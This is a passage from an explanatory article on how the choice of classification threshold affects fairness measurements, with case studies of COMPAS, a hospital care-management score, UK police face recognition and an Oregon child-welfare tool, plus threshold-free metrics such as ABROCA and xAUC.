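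Averaging removes only the direct effect of recorded group membership, so a gap remains if other features, such as marital status, are correlated with the group.

The curves show only the parity gap, so they don't show whether the TPR and FPR gaps also shrink at every threshold. The single-cutoff results include the average odds difference, which changes from −0.096 to +0.008 for logistic regression on Adult, but TPR and FPR gaps of opposite sign could cancel in that average. The study gives confidence intervals for the single-cutoff results but describes none for the curves.

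The two parts of the study also compare different sets of methods. At a single cutoff on Adult, reject option classification has the smallest parity gaps, about −0.05. It changes decisions near the cutoff in favour of the disadvantaged group, and it lowers accuracy by more than six percentage points. The study doesn't include this method in its curves, so they can't show whether it would still have the smallest gap at other thresholds.

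The curves compare methods at the same thresholds, but averaging changes how many people score above each threshold. If fewer people score above a high threshold after averaging, the parity gap may shrink for that reason alone.

Sometimes a sweep shows that the cutoff hardly matters. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) tests AI models that score CVs from 0 to 100, and measures how often a CV's label changes when the same model scores it again. The main results use a cutoff of 50, the midpoint of the scale, but GPT-6 Luna had the highest rate of changed labels at all 91 whole-number cutoffs from 5 to 95. Among the models accessed through an API, JEV had the lowest rate at cutoffs from 22 to 73, but GPT-6.1 Sol equalled or beat it at 23 cutoffs outside that range. The study measures consistency rather than a gap between groups, but the same check would work for a fairness ranking.

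### Choosing a cutoff that passes a test

A developer who controls the cutoff can try many thresholds, find one where the classifier passes the required fairness measure, and report only that result. In the earlier example with unequal spreads, a developer who had to meet a limit on the TPR gap could choose a threshold of 2, where the gap is zero.

The four-fifths rule is open to the same tactic. *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule”* (Raghavan and Kim, 2024) gives an example in which 67% of Black applicants and 90% of white applicants are selected. The ratio is 0.74, so the process fails. If both groups' scores are normally distributed with equal spreads, lowering the cutoff by a quarter of a standard deviation raises the rates to about 75% and 94%. The ratio is then 0.81, which passes, although no applicant's score has changed. The disparity in rejections gets worse, with the rejection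 rate for Black applicants rising from 3.3 to 3.9 times the rate for white applicants.

Some fairness tools carry out this search openly. One of them, GetFair, chooses a single cutoff for everyone by maximising

λ × fairness + (1 − λ) × accuracy

where a larger λ gives fairness more weight. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) tested it on an early warning system for students. The share of domestic students classified as positive rose from 75.6% to 79.4%, while the share of international students stayed at about 91.6%. The gap narrowed from 16 to 12 percentage points because more domestic students received the positive label, which moved the system closer to labelling everyone positive. The study calls single-threshold tuning "a weak fairness lever". That also suggests a limit on manipulation, since a shared cutoff may be unable to hide a large gap without making the classifier obviously less useful.

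The cutoff is one of several choices that a developer can exploit. Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024) show that a single model can have widely different values of a fairness metric depending on how it is evaluated. *Fairness Hacking* (2023) describes searching among metrics for one that makes a system look fair. *D-Hacking* (Black, Gillis and Hall, 2024) examines the related risk that a model chosen for low measured discrimination will not stay fair on new data. A developer who tests 99 thresholds on four metrics has 396 results to choose from, and some may look fair by chance.

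Fixing the threshold before the test prevents researchers from searching for one that flatters their method. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends basing the threshold on a requirement of the deployment, such as the costs of the two kinds of error, or else setting it on validation data with a preliminary ordinary model. All methods then use the same threshold. However, this would not prevent the employer's rescaled model from looking fairer than the original.

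### Matching models before comparing them

Matching solves the rescaling problem by giving each model its own cutoff, chosen so that an outcome such as the selection rate is the same for every model. To match selection rates, an analyst picks a rate, finds the cutoff that produces it for each model on validation data, and compares the fairness gaps on test data. For the employer to select 390 people, the original model needs a cutoff of 0.5 and the rescaled model needs one of about 0.67. The two models then select the same people, so both have an equal opportunity difference of −0.20.

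Matching selection rates makes sense when the number of places is fixed. If false alarms are the main constraint, as in fraud detection, the analyst can choose cutoffs that give each model the same overall FPR and compare the TPR gaps. Any remaining difference reflects how the models rank people rather than how many people each one classifies as positive at a threshold of 0.5.

Matching models on plain accuracy is less reliable. Accuracy usually rises to a peak and then falls as the cutoff moves, so a model can have the same accuracy at a lenient cutoff and a strict one but very different selection rates. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) trained many models on small subsets of data and evaluated each on the full population. On many datasets, models with similar accuracy had widely different selection-rate gaps. The paper presents this as evidence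 that retraining can yield a less discriminatory model. Some of the variation could also come from differences in how many people the models select, and comparing them at equal selection rates would show how much of the variation remains.

Comparing models at one matched point can still mislead, because the better model may change along the range. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* compared SAFER with a penalty based on a standard test statistic, matching the two on log-loss. On Adult, SAFER had the lower unfairness at a log-loss of about 0.34 (0.028 against 0.040), but the other penalty did slightly better at about 0.39 (0.002 against 0.005). Both differences are small compared with the variation between runs, so the paper advises reading the whole frontier rather than individual rows. An analyst can compare classifiers across the whole range by plotting each model's gap against its selection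 rate.

Fairness methods should also be compared at the same level of strictness. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* identifies two common errors in earlier comparisons: the methods started from different underlying models, and they allowed different amounts of remaining unfairness. Its remedy, unprocessing, roughly reverses the usual adjustment of thresholds for fairness, so that an analyst can compare the underlying models without fairness constraints.

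## Deployed systems examined at more than one threshold

The choice of cutoff has also shaped public arguments about systems used by courts, hospitals and police forces. The best known concerns COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend.

### Recidivism scores in Florida

COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10. Northpointe, the company behind it, labels 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. In 2016 ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with two years of their later criminal records. Its data file has one row for each of 7,214 defendants, as *Predicting Crime* shows. ProPublica counted medium and high scores together as a prediction of reoffending, which puts the cutoff between 4 and 5:

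| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate of reoffending | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Share of those labelled positive who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have a medium or high score. Northpointe objected that combining medium and high scores inflated the false positive rate. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* reproduces this objection.

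A higher cutoff lowers the false positive rate for both groups, so the objection doesn't settle whether a disparity remains. The distribution of scores suggests that one does. In the 6,172 cases that ProPublica kept for its statistical models, 57.6% of Black defendants and 33.1% of white defendants scored above 4, while 26.6% and 10.6% scored above 7. Moving the cutoff from medium to high therefore narrows the difference in selection rates from 24.5 to 16.0 percentage points but raises their ratio from 1.7 to 2.5.

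Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, plotted the error rates at every possible cutoff. The false positive rate was higher for Black defendants across the range, and the false negative rate was lower. The predictive value, which is the share of people labelled positive who reoffend, was much closer between the groups at most cutoffs. The curves rule out the possibility that ProPublica had simply picked an unlucky cutoff. Chouldechova also showed how the quantities are connected. With base rate p and predictive value v,

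FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × TPR

ProPublica's figures give a false positive rate of 1.06 × 0.59 × 0.72 = 0.45 for Black defendants and 0.65 × 0.69 × 0.52 = 0.23 for white defendants. Even if both groups had the same predictive value and true positive rate, the first factor would make the false positive rate 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants.

ProPublica's reply to Northpointe misinterprets likelihood ratios (TPR divided by FPR), which it calculated as about 1.6 for Black defendants and 2.2 for white defendants. ProPublica took this to mean that a white defendant with a higher score is more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with a higher score. But in its own counts, 59% of white defendants with higher scores reoffended, compared with 63% of Black defendants with higher scores. A likelihood ratio measures how much a higher score raises the odds of reoffending,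 and those odds started lower for white defendants.

ProPublica's data file was also flawed because it included some reoffenders followed for less than two years but left out non-reoffenders with equally short records. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) corrects this and finds a two-year reoffending rate of 36.2% instead of 45.1%. The correction substantially changes the predictive values but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, because each is calculated only among people with the same outcome. ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds, but any predictive-value curve drawn from the original file is too high. Later research looks beyond individual cutoffs and compares how COMPAS ranks people across groups.

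### A score for extra medical care

A second case shows that even a full sweep of selection rates can miss a disparity. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial score that a large American hospital used to choose patients for a care-management programme. Their data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. Patients above the 97th percentile of the score qualified automatically, and the hospital asked doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

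Black patients made up about 12% of the sample but 17.7% of those above the 97th percentile, so their selection rate was more than one and a half times that of white patients. An analyst who looked only at the statistical parity difference would have concluded that the score favoured Black patients.

Obermeyer and colleagues compared patients with the same score and found that, at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. The developers had trained the score to predict medical costs, and American health care spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. A score can therefore predict costs accurately for both groups and still understate how ill Black patients are.

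To measure the effect on enrolment, the researchers simulated replacing the healthiest white patients above a cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy in both groups. They repeated this at successive percentiles. The share of Black patients rose at every cutoff above the 50th percentile, and at the 97th it rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. Because the simulation used recorded health to make the swaps, 46.5% is a benchmark for an ideal selection, not what a retrained model would achieve. When the researchers trained their own models, Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% under a model that predicted costs and 26.7% under one that predicted chronic conditions.

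The manufacturer repeated the main analysis on 3.7 million patients and worked with the researchers on a new score that combined costs with health. At the same score, Black patients had more chronic illness than White patients, and the new score reduced this excess by 84%. New York's health and insurance regulators wrote to the parent company within days of the study's publication. In 2024, the federal government adopted a rule requiring health providers to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination by such tools.

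### Face searches in the British police database

The most detailed recent evidence comes from Britain, where police use face recognition to search custody photographs for people seen in CCTV or phone footage. The Police National Database holds about 19 million of these photographs. Its algorithm, made by Cognitec, gives each pair of faces a similarity score and returns the best matches above a threshold as candidates for officers to review.

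Britain's national measurement institute tested the algorithm for the Home Office, the interior ministry, and published the results in the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). The test used photographs of 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 custody images, split equally between women and men from three ethnic groups. In 3,914 searches, the person was not in the database, so any candidate above the threshold was wrong. The false positive rate here is the share of those searches that returned somebody:

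| Threshold | Black women | Black men | Asian women | Asian men | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 9.9% | 0.4% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.75 | 38.5% | 6.2% | 20.9% | 15.8% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| 0.70 | 71.6% | 26.8% | 48.0% | 38.6% | 14.9% | 8.4% |

In another 3,513 searches, the person was in the database. The true positive rate is the share of these that returned the right person among the top two candidates:

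| Threshold | Black people | Asian people | White people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 86.9% | 97.9% | 91.3% |
| 0.85 | 96.8% | 99.2% | 96.9% |
| 0.80 | 99.2% | 99.4% | 98.7% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 100.0% | 99.1% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 100.0% | 99.7% |

As the threshold rises from 0.80 to 0.90, the disparity between groups shifts from false positives to true positives. At 0.80, the true positive rates are nearly equal, but the false positive rates differ. An evaluation at 0.90 alone would have shown no false positives in any group but an 11-point gap in the true positive rate between Asian and Black people. The Laboratory tested for statistically significant differences in false positives at 0.80 and in true positives at 0.90. At 0.85, both gaps are small, and the overall true positive rate is 1.6 points lower than at 0.80.

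At a threshold of 0.80, the system produces false positives for Black women almost 100 times as often as for white women. News coverage often repeats this ratio, but it falls to about 12 at 0.75 and 5 at 0.70, even as the gap between the two rates grows from 10 percentage points to 35 and then 57. The rate for white women at 0.80 is also very uncertain, since the estimate and its standard error are both 0.1%, as they would be if a single volunteer accounted for all the false positives. Black women clearly have the higher rate, but the estimates are too imprecise to tell whether the ratio is 100 or, say, 50.

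These figures don't transfer directly to the police database, which differs from the test database in size and composition. It has about 100 times as many images, so a search at the same threshold has more chances of producing a false match. Black women accounted for a sixth of the test database but only 1% of the arrests that the Laboratory cites, whereas white men accounted for 69% of arrests. False matches mostly involve people of the same ethnicity and sex. If the police database resembles the arrest figures, a white man has far more potential lookalikes in it than he had in the test, so the real disparity could be smaller than the measured one.

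A false match also puts the lookalike in the database at risk, since that person may become a suspect. The National Physical Laboratory estimated who would appear as the top candidate if the searched faces had the same mix of ethnicity and sex as people arrested. Without a threshold, every search for someone not in the database returns a wrong candidate. In 1,000 such searches, the top candidate is a Black woman about 40 times and a white man about 470 times. With a threshold of 0.70, only 13% of these searches return anyone, and the counts fall to about 12 and 38. The threshold protects both groups, but it removes 92% of the false matches to white men and only 70% of those to Black women, and Black women's share of the wrong candidates rises from 4% to 9%.

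### The dispute over the police threshold

UK police chiefs learned of the bias in their facial recognition technology in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report from National Police Chiefs' Council documents that the council ordered a higher threshold. This greatly reduced the bias, but also cut the share of searches that returned a potential match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit", and the council reversed the change the following month.

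At 25,000 searches a month, roughly the volume the Home Office gives, the change would have cut the number of searches with a potential match from 14,000 (56%) to 3,500 (14%). Nobody has published how many of the lost matches were correct, but the test results allow a rough estimate. If real searches behaved like those in the test, and the higher setting performed like 0.90, with no false positives and a true positive rate of 92%, then about 15% of the people searched for were in the database. At the lower setting, at most 15% of searches could then have returned a correct match, and at least 41% would have returned only the wrong people.

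This calculation probably exaggerates the share of wrong matches. Blurred or angled CCTV images lower the scores of correct matches too, so the higher threshold would have removed more correct matches than it did in the test. The police may well be right to complain that they lost useful leads, but a fall in the number of returned candidates isn't evidence of it, because removing false matches also reduces that number.

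The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* reports that Police Scotland's 3,813 searches of the same database led to 57 positive matches or leads (1.5%). Scottish officers may submit different images or record results differently, but the gap between 1.5% and 56% also suggests that most searches that return a candidate never produce a useful lead.

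The police and the Home Office refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold is in use. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test reports that, at the operational setting, the algorithm returned the right person in over 99% of searches where that person was in the database. In the Laboratory's figures, the true positive rate is 97.4% at 0.85 and 99.0% at 0.80, so the operational threshold is probably no higher than about 0.80. At thresholds of 0.80 and below, the false positive rate for Black women in the test was at least 9.9%. The Home Office described the problem as arising "in a limited set of circumstances". It gave the true positive rate at the operational setting but no false positive rate for any group.

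Ministers first heard of the bias in October 2024, according to a government statement on Parallel Parliament's *Police* page. The data protection regulator heard of it only in late November 2025, as its deputy commissioner complained in the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

The government asked the police inspectorate to investigate, and the inspectors reported in November 2026. They found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). Some investigators didn't know that a match was a lead, not evidence. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article from a face-recognition vendor, gives the inspectors' count of 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026,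 of which 74% returned at least one possible match. In 2024, the share was 56%. A lower threshold could explain the rise, but so could a larger database, different images or a count that includes other systems.

Earlier that month the government had promised legislation. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) proposes an independent body that can enforce standards, and specific powers and duties for police who use the technology.

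### Other face-recognition algorithms

The choice of threshold matters less when an algorithm separates matching from non-matching faces better. The Laboratory also tested an Idemia algorithm that the Home Office intends for a new national service. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* reports that every group had a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of 0% at all thresholds from 3052 to 3981 on Idemia's own scale. On poorer images, such as CCTV stills, the scores of matching and non-matching faces would probably overlap, so the range of thresholds with no errors could be much narrower or absent.

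London's Metropolitan Police uses an algorithm from NEC for live cameras that scan passers-by. In 2023 the Laboratory found that the algorithm could produce equitable outcomes across sex and ethnicity at a threshold of 0.6, Computer Weekly reported. According to ID Tech, 0.6 is the default threshold and the one the force uses. Lower thresholds let more faces through as possible matches, so the finding applies to the force's practice only while it keeps the threshold at 0.6.

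The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the broadest testing programme, covering hundreds of algorithms. In a 2019 study it found that false positive rates often differed between demographic groups by factors of 10 to more than 100. According to the Federation of American Scientists, as relayed by CaraComp, the best system in March 2025 produced 358 false positives among West African women over 65 for every one among Eastern European men aged 35 to 50. The categories match those NIST uses. The figure compares the extremes of many groups, and readers can't tell how many people it affects without the threshold and the two underlying rates. In the British test, the ratio between the false match rates for Black and white women fell by a factor of 20 as the threshold dropped from 0.80 to 0.70, while false matches became far more common in both groups.

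### A child-welfare score with three cutoffs

Some systems use several cutoffs at once, so their developers have to consider fairness at each. Purdy and Glass (2020), in *The Pursuit of Algorithmic Fairness*, describe a tool that they built for Oregon's child-welfare agency. It predicts whether a child who returns from foster care to their parents will be back in care within a year, as happened in 17% of cases. The agency intended it to support caseworkers' decisions. Three thresholds divide children into four levels of risk. (A positive label means a predicted failure, so a false positive could keep a child away from a home that would have been stable.)

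The middle threshold is the average predicted risk, which lets staff see whether a child is above or below average. The lowest is the median risk among children below that average, and the highest is the 75th percentile among those above it. A working group that included caseworkers, foster parents and former foster children chose equal false positive and false negative rates across four ethnic groups as the fairness goal. Purdy and Glass measured this by taking the lowest ratio between any two groups' rates for either error, so 1 means parity.

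The uncorrected tool had ratios of 0.68, 0.61 and 0.59 from the lowest threshold to the highest. At the middle threshold, 34.0% of Black children whose return home would succeed had an above-average risk score, compared with 20.6% of Hispanic, Pacific Islander and Asian children. An audit at the lowest threshold alone would have found a clear disparity, but a somewhat smaller one than at the other two thresholds.

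The correction gave each group its own thresholds:

| Threshold | Uncorrected, all groups | Black | Hispanic, Pacific Islander or Asian | Native American | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.042 | 0.046 | 0.032 | 0.048 | 0.041 |
| Average | 0.128 | 0.146 | 0.110 | 0.135 | 0.124 |
| High | 0.349 | 0.387 | 0.313 | 0.376 | 0.352 |

The adjustments differ between thresholds. Native American children need the highest predicted risk to cross the lowest threshold, while Black children need the highest to cross the other two. An agency that applied one threshold's correction to the others would therefore have got some wrong. At the highest threshold, the correction raised the ratio from 0.59 to 0.87. Across all three, it changed the risk level of fewer than 5% of children. Purdy and Glass acknowledge that these results may be optimistic, because they used the same data to choose the thresholds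 and to evaluate them.

### Missing outcomes and changed behaviour

The Oregon tool can learn only from children who went home, because nobody knows whether a return would have succeeded for the others. Of children who have been in care for 90 days, 36% return to their parents within a year. The measured error rates therefore describe children whom caseworkers and courts had judged ready to go home, but the agency intended to use the tool on all children at 90 days. If caseworkers were more cautious about returning Black children, for example, the Black children in the data would be unusually low-risk. The gap in error rates between groups could then be larger or smaller among all children in care than in the data, at every threshold.

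Decisions can also change the outcomes used to judge them. If a high score leads the agency to give a family extra support, and the child stays home as a result, the case will count as a false positive even if the original prediction was right. Extra care for patients above the hospital's 97th percentile may prevent some of the illness that the score predicted. In Broward County, judges could see COMPAS scores, and a defendant detained because of a high score had fewer opportunities to reoffend. These effects depend on the threshold in use when the data were collected, so error rates calculated from old records at a different threshold can differ from those that would occur if that threshold were used.

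The data on police searches have a more basic gap, because forces often don't record what happened. Police chiefs' documents listed no wrongful arrests from the database's face searches as of November 2025, but Wilding and Boffey note that nobody knows how many people officers have questioned after a false match. The inspectors found in 2026 that police did not always log their searches, according to CaraComp. A person could become a suspect without a record of why.

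Officers may also change their behavior when the threshold changes. The National Physical Laboratory tested the algorithm without the officers who review its candidates. Officers who see many poor matches at a low threshold may learn to distrust them, while those who see few candidates at a high threshold may check each one less carefully, which would be dangerous among investigators who already mistake a match for evidence. Officers might also stop submitting blurred images, or submit more photographs of the same suspect to get a result. The month with the higher threshold could have provided evidence of these effects, but the published figures cover only the number of potential matches. A force could learn much more by randomly assigning searches to one of two thresholds and recording whether investigators later confirmed or ruled out each candidate.

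## Single numbers that summarise all thresholds

It is hard to rank ten models by comparing their curves, so researchers often summarise each model's results across all thresholds in one number. That number depends on how much weight each threshold gets and on whether the analyst compares the two groups at the same threshold or at the same false positive rate. The second choice can determine whether a model looks fair.

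### The difference in AUC

The simplest summary is the unprivileged group's AUC minus the privileged group's. AUC is the true positive rate averaged over all false positive rates from 0 to 1, which is the average height of the ROC curve. So the AUC difference is the average signed vertical distance between the two groups' curves.

For the employer's applicants, the difference in AUC between the two groups is almost zero. If candidates who score between two known cutoffs count as tied, the AUC is 0.833 in the unprivileged group and 0.835 in the privileged group. Yet the TPR gap at a cutoff of 0.5 is −0.20.

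A starker case is the earlier example in which every unprivileged score is half a point lower. In each group, the positive scores are centred two points above the negative scores, so both groups have an AUC of 0.921 and their ROC curves coincide. At a shared threshold of 1.75, the TPR gap is still −0.197.

The AUC difference misses this gap because comparing ROC curves means comparing the groups at equal false positive rates, which they reach at different thresholds. To get a false positive rate of 10%, the privileged group needs a threshold of 1.28 and the unprivileged group needs 0.78. At those thresholds, both have a true positive rate of 76%. If a system applies 1.28 to everyone, the unprivileged group's false positive rate is 4% and its true positive rate is 59%. Becker, Dumitrasc and Broelemann (2023), in *Standardized Interpretable Fairness Measures for Continuous Risk Scores*, conclude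 for this reason that comparing the groups' ROC curves is not sufficient. For example, a lender could add 50 points to every man's credit score without changing the AUC for men or for women.

AUC also doesn't depend on the base rate, so a positive label can be much less reliable in one group than in another with the same AUC. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on predicting rare violence, gives an example with an AUC of about 0.70. In it, roughly 70% of the people labelled positive are truly positive at a base rate of 50%, but only about 10% are at a base rate of 3%. The exact shares depend on the cutoff. If positives are 2.33 times as likely as negatives to be labelled positive, the shares are 70% and 7%.

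### ABROCA

When two ROC curves cross, the unprivileged group does better at some false positive rates and worse at others, and the two can cancel in the AUC difference. In 2019 Josh Gardner, Christopher Brooks and Ryan Baker proposed ABROCA, the absolute between-ROC area, which ignores the sign:

ABROCA = ∫₀¹ |ROC_u(x) − ROC_p(x)| dx

Here ROC_u(x) and ROC_p(x) are the true positive rates of the unprivileged and privileged groups when each has a false positive rate of x. ABROCA is never smaller than the absolute AUC difference, and the two are equal if the curves don't cross.

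Suppose the scores of truly negative people centre on 0 in both groups, with a standard deviation of 1. The scores of truly positive people centre on 2 in the privileged group, with a standard deviation of 1, and on 2.55 in the unprivileged group, with a standard deviation of 1.5. Both groups have an AUC of 0.921, so the AUC difference is zero. At a false positive rate of 1%, however, the true positive rate is 56% in the unprivileged group and 37% in the privileged group. At a false positive rate of 50%, it is 96% in the unprivileged group and 98% in the privileged group.

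ABROCA is 0.023 in this example. It detects the crossing but makes it look minor, because the gap is large only at very low false positive rates, which take up little of the axis. Those rates may be the only ones that matter to a bank's fraud team that must not block more than 1% of honest customers.

### How large ABROCA can be by chance

Sampling error inflates ABROCA, as it does any measure built on absolute gaps. Borchers and Baker (2025), in *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, measured the effect by simulating two groups of equal size with identical ROC curves and an AUC of 0.8. For each sample size, they generated 1,000 datasets, trained a logistic regression on 80% of each and computed ABROCA on the rest. The true value was zero, but these were the medians:

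| Test cases | Median ABROCA |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.08 |
| 500 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 |

With 100 test cases, 97.5% of the simulated values were above about 0.03. The inflation was worse when 90% of cases belonged to one group or to one outcome class, and worst when both were true.

ABROCA is most useful when the curves cross, since otherwise it gives no information beyond the AUC difference. Borchers and Baker point out that it is also most inflated when the two AUCs are close, which is when a crossing matters most. The ABROCA of 0.023 in the example above is below the median that chance alone produced with 1,000 test cases, so an analyst with a test set of that size could easily dismiss a 19-point gap in true positive rates as noise.

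Resampling adds noise of its own, so an ordinary bootstrap interval doesn't solve the problem. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (*Accuracy Is Not Enough*, 2026) audited models that predict whether a student will answer the next question correctly. For one model, tested on Open University students from areas with different levels of deprivation, ABROCA was 0.004, which is below its entire 95% bootstrap interval of 0.005 to 0.016. They therefore judged significance with a permutation test, which gave a p-value of 0.87.

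In *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, Borchers (2025) found that ABROCA follows no standard statistical distribution and then developed a test of the same type. The analyst shuffles the group labels many times and recomputes ABROCA after each shuffle. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produce a larger value than the real labels do.

The test needs a lot of data. With 1,000 test cases, half in each group, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the groups' AUCs differed by 0.1 or more. For a difference of 0.05, the chance of detection was well below 80% even with 2,000 cases. When 90% of cases belonged to one group or one outcome class, the chance was low even with 2,000 cases and a difference of 0.1. A non-significant ABROCA result from a few hundred students is therefore weak evidence that a model is fair.

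Shuffling also assumes that the groups are interchangeable if there is no bias. That was true in the simulations, but real groups often have different base rates even when their ROC curves are the same, which makes the p-value only approximate.

### Comparing people across groups with xAUC

Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, proposed the xAUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case from one group has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative case from the other. Two groups have two xAUCs, one for each group the positive case can come from, and the difference between them is the measure of unfairness.

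For normally distributed scores, the formula is

xAUC = Φ( (μ₁ − μ₀) / √(σ₁² + σ₀²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, μ₁ and σ₁ are the mean and standard deviation of the positives in one group, and μ₀ and σ₀ are those of the negatives in the other. In the shifted example, unprivileged positives centre 1.5 points above privileged negatives, so they outrank them with probability Φ(1.5/√2) = 0.856. Privileged positives centre 2.5 points above unprivileged negatives and outrank them with probability 0.961. The xAUC difference is −0.106, although both groups have the same AUC.

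The employer's two xAUCs are even further apart. A suitable unprivileged candidate outranks an unsuitable privileged one 75% of the time, while a suitable privileged candidate outranks an unsuitable unprivileged one 90% of the time. xAUC reveals these gaps because it puts both groups on one scale, as a system with a shared threshold does.

Kallus and Zhou applied it to the COMPAS data. They trained their own logistic regression instead of using the COMPAS scores, and set it up so that a higher score meant a lower risk of reoffending:

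| Comparison | Probability of correct ranking |
|---|---|
| Black non-reoffender above Black reoffender (AUC) | 0.737 |
| White non-reoffender above white reoffender (AUC) | 0.701 |
| Black non-reoffender above white reoffender (xAUC) | 0.604 |
| White non-reoffender above Black reoffender (xAUC) | 0.813 |

The model has a slightly higher AUC for Black defendants than for white defendants. Northpointe had cited similar AUCs for the two groups in its defence of COMPAS. But a Black defendant who did not reoffend had a 60% chance of ranking as safer than a white defendant who did, while a white defendant who did not reoffend had an 81% chance of ranking as safer than a Black defendant who did. The gap of 0.21 between these two xAUCs is too large to be explained by chance, since their standard errors are about 0.02. The model ranked 15 white reoffenders as safer than nearly all the Black defendants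 who did not reoffend.

Corbett-Davies and Goel's objection to comparing error rates applies here too. With normal scores and equal spreads, the xAUC difference is zero only if the mean scores of the positives and negatives add up to the same total in each group. The difference therefore mostly measures whether one group has higher scores overall, as we would expect from a calibrated score when base rates differ. Kallus and Zhou acknowledge that calling the gap unfair assumes that innocent people from each group should face the same risk of misranking, whatever the base rates. They present xAUC as a diagnostic and are cautious about adjusting scores to equalise it. *FairPOT* (2025), a method for balancing AUC against fairness, does use it as a target, and counts a model as fair if the xAUC difference is within a chosen tolerance.

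The xAUC difference can also be zero when the groups' AUCs differ. In the earlier example of a score that is less informative about the unprivileged group, both xAUCs are 0.856, but the AUC is 0.921 in the privileged group and 0.760 in the unprivileged group.

### Subgroup AUCs for text classifiers

Software that moderates online comments often gives each comment a score for toxicity, and such models can learn to treat the mere mention of a group as a sign of abuse. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, developed a set of measures for this problem. They compare comments that mention a particular group with all other comments, which they call the background:

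- **Subgroup AUC** is the ordinary AUC among comments that mention the group.
- **BPSN AUC** (background positive, subgroup negative) is the chance that a toxic background comment outranks a harmless comment that mentions the group. A low value means that harmless comments about the group are likely to become false positives.
- **BNSP AUC** (background negative, subgroup positive) is the chance that a toxic comment that mentions the group outranks a harmless background comment. A low value points to false negatives.

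With only two groups, the BPSN and BNSP AUCs are the two xAUCs. Borkan and colleagues recommend reporting them separately because the direction of the error matters to a moderator and may not be clear from a single number.

The average equality gap is the probability that a positive from the subgroup scores higher than a positive from the background, minus one half, so it ranges from −0.5 to 0.5. A second version compares negatives in the same way. In the shifted example, both are −0.138.

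The average equality gap can detect a shift that the AUCs miss. If a model gives every comment about a group a slightly higher score but still ranks all toxic comments above all harmless ones, the three AUCs equal 1, while both equality gaps are positive. However, the average equality gap is signed, so positive and negative gaps at different thresholds can cancel. Borkan and colleagues give an example in which the subgroup's scores have the same averages as the background's but a wider spread, and none of their measures detects bias.

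### The average gap over all thresholds

Another approach is to average the fairness curve itself, ignoring its sign. For selection rates and scores between 0 and 1, with every threshold counting equally, the average is

∫₀¹ |S_u(t) − S_p(t)| dt

where S_u(t) and S_p(t) are again the groups' selection rates at threshold t. Jiang and colleagues prove that this equals the Wasserstein-1 distance between the two groups' score distributions. The distance is the smallest average amount by which we would have to move the unprivileged group's scores to give them the same distribution as the privileged group's.

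A short proof counts the decisions that change when the scores move:

1. If a person's score moves from s to s′, their decision changes only at thresholds between the two, which make up a share |s − s′| of all thresholds. The average distance moved therefore equals the share of decisions that change, averaged over all thresholds.
2. At each threshold t, the moves must take the group's selection rate from S_u(t) to S_p(t), so at least |S_u(t) − S_p(t)| of the group must cross t. The average distance moved can't be smaller than the average gap.
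3. Now move the scores so that everyone keeps their place in the order. Two people can't cross the same threshold in opposite directions, because they would have to swap places. The share who cross t is then exactly |S_u(t) − S_p(t)|, and the average distance equals the average gap.

Suppose the unprivileged group has three people with scores of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and the privileged group has three with 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. Moving the unprivileged group's scores to match the privileged group's, in order, raises them by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, an average of 0.2. The selection rates differ by one third at thresholds from 0.2 to 0.3 and from 0.4 to 0.9, and are equal elsewhere, so the average gap over thresholds from 0 to 1 is 1/3 × 0.6 = 0.2. At a randomly chosen threshold, this move would change an average of 20% of the unprivileged group's decisions.

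Becker and colleagues extend the result to true and false positive rates by applying it only to people who are truly positive or truly negative, respectively. They also show that the average gap is at least as large as the difference between the groups' average scores. If the employer's score is calibrated within each group, the average scores equal the base rates of 0.25 and 0.50, so the average gap in selection rates is at least 0.25.

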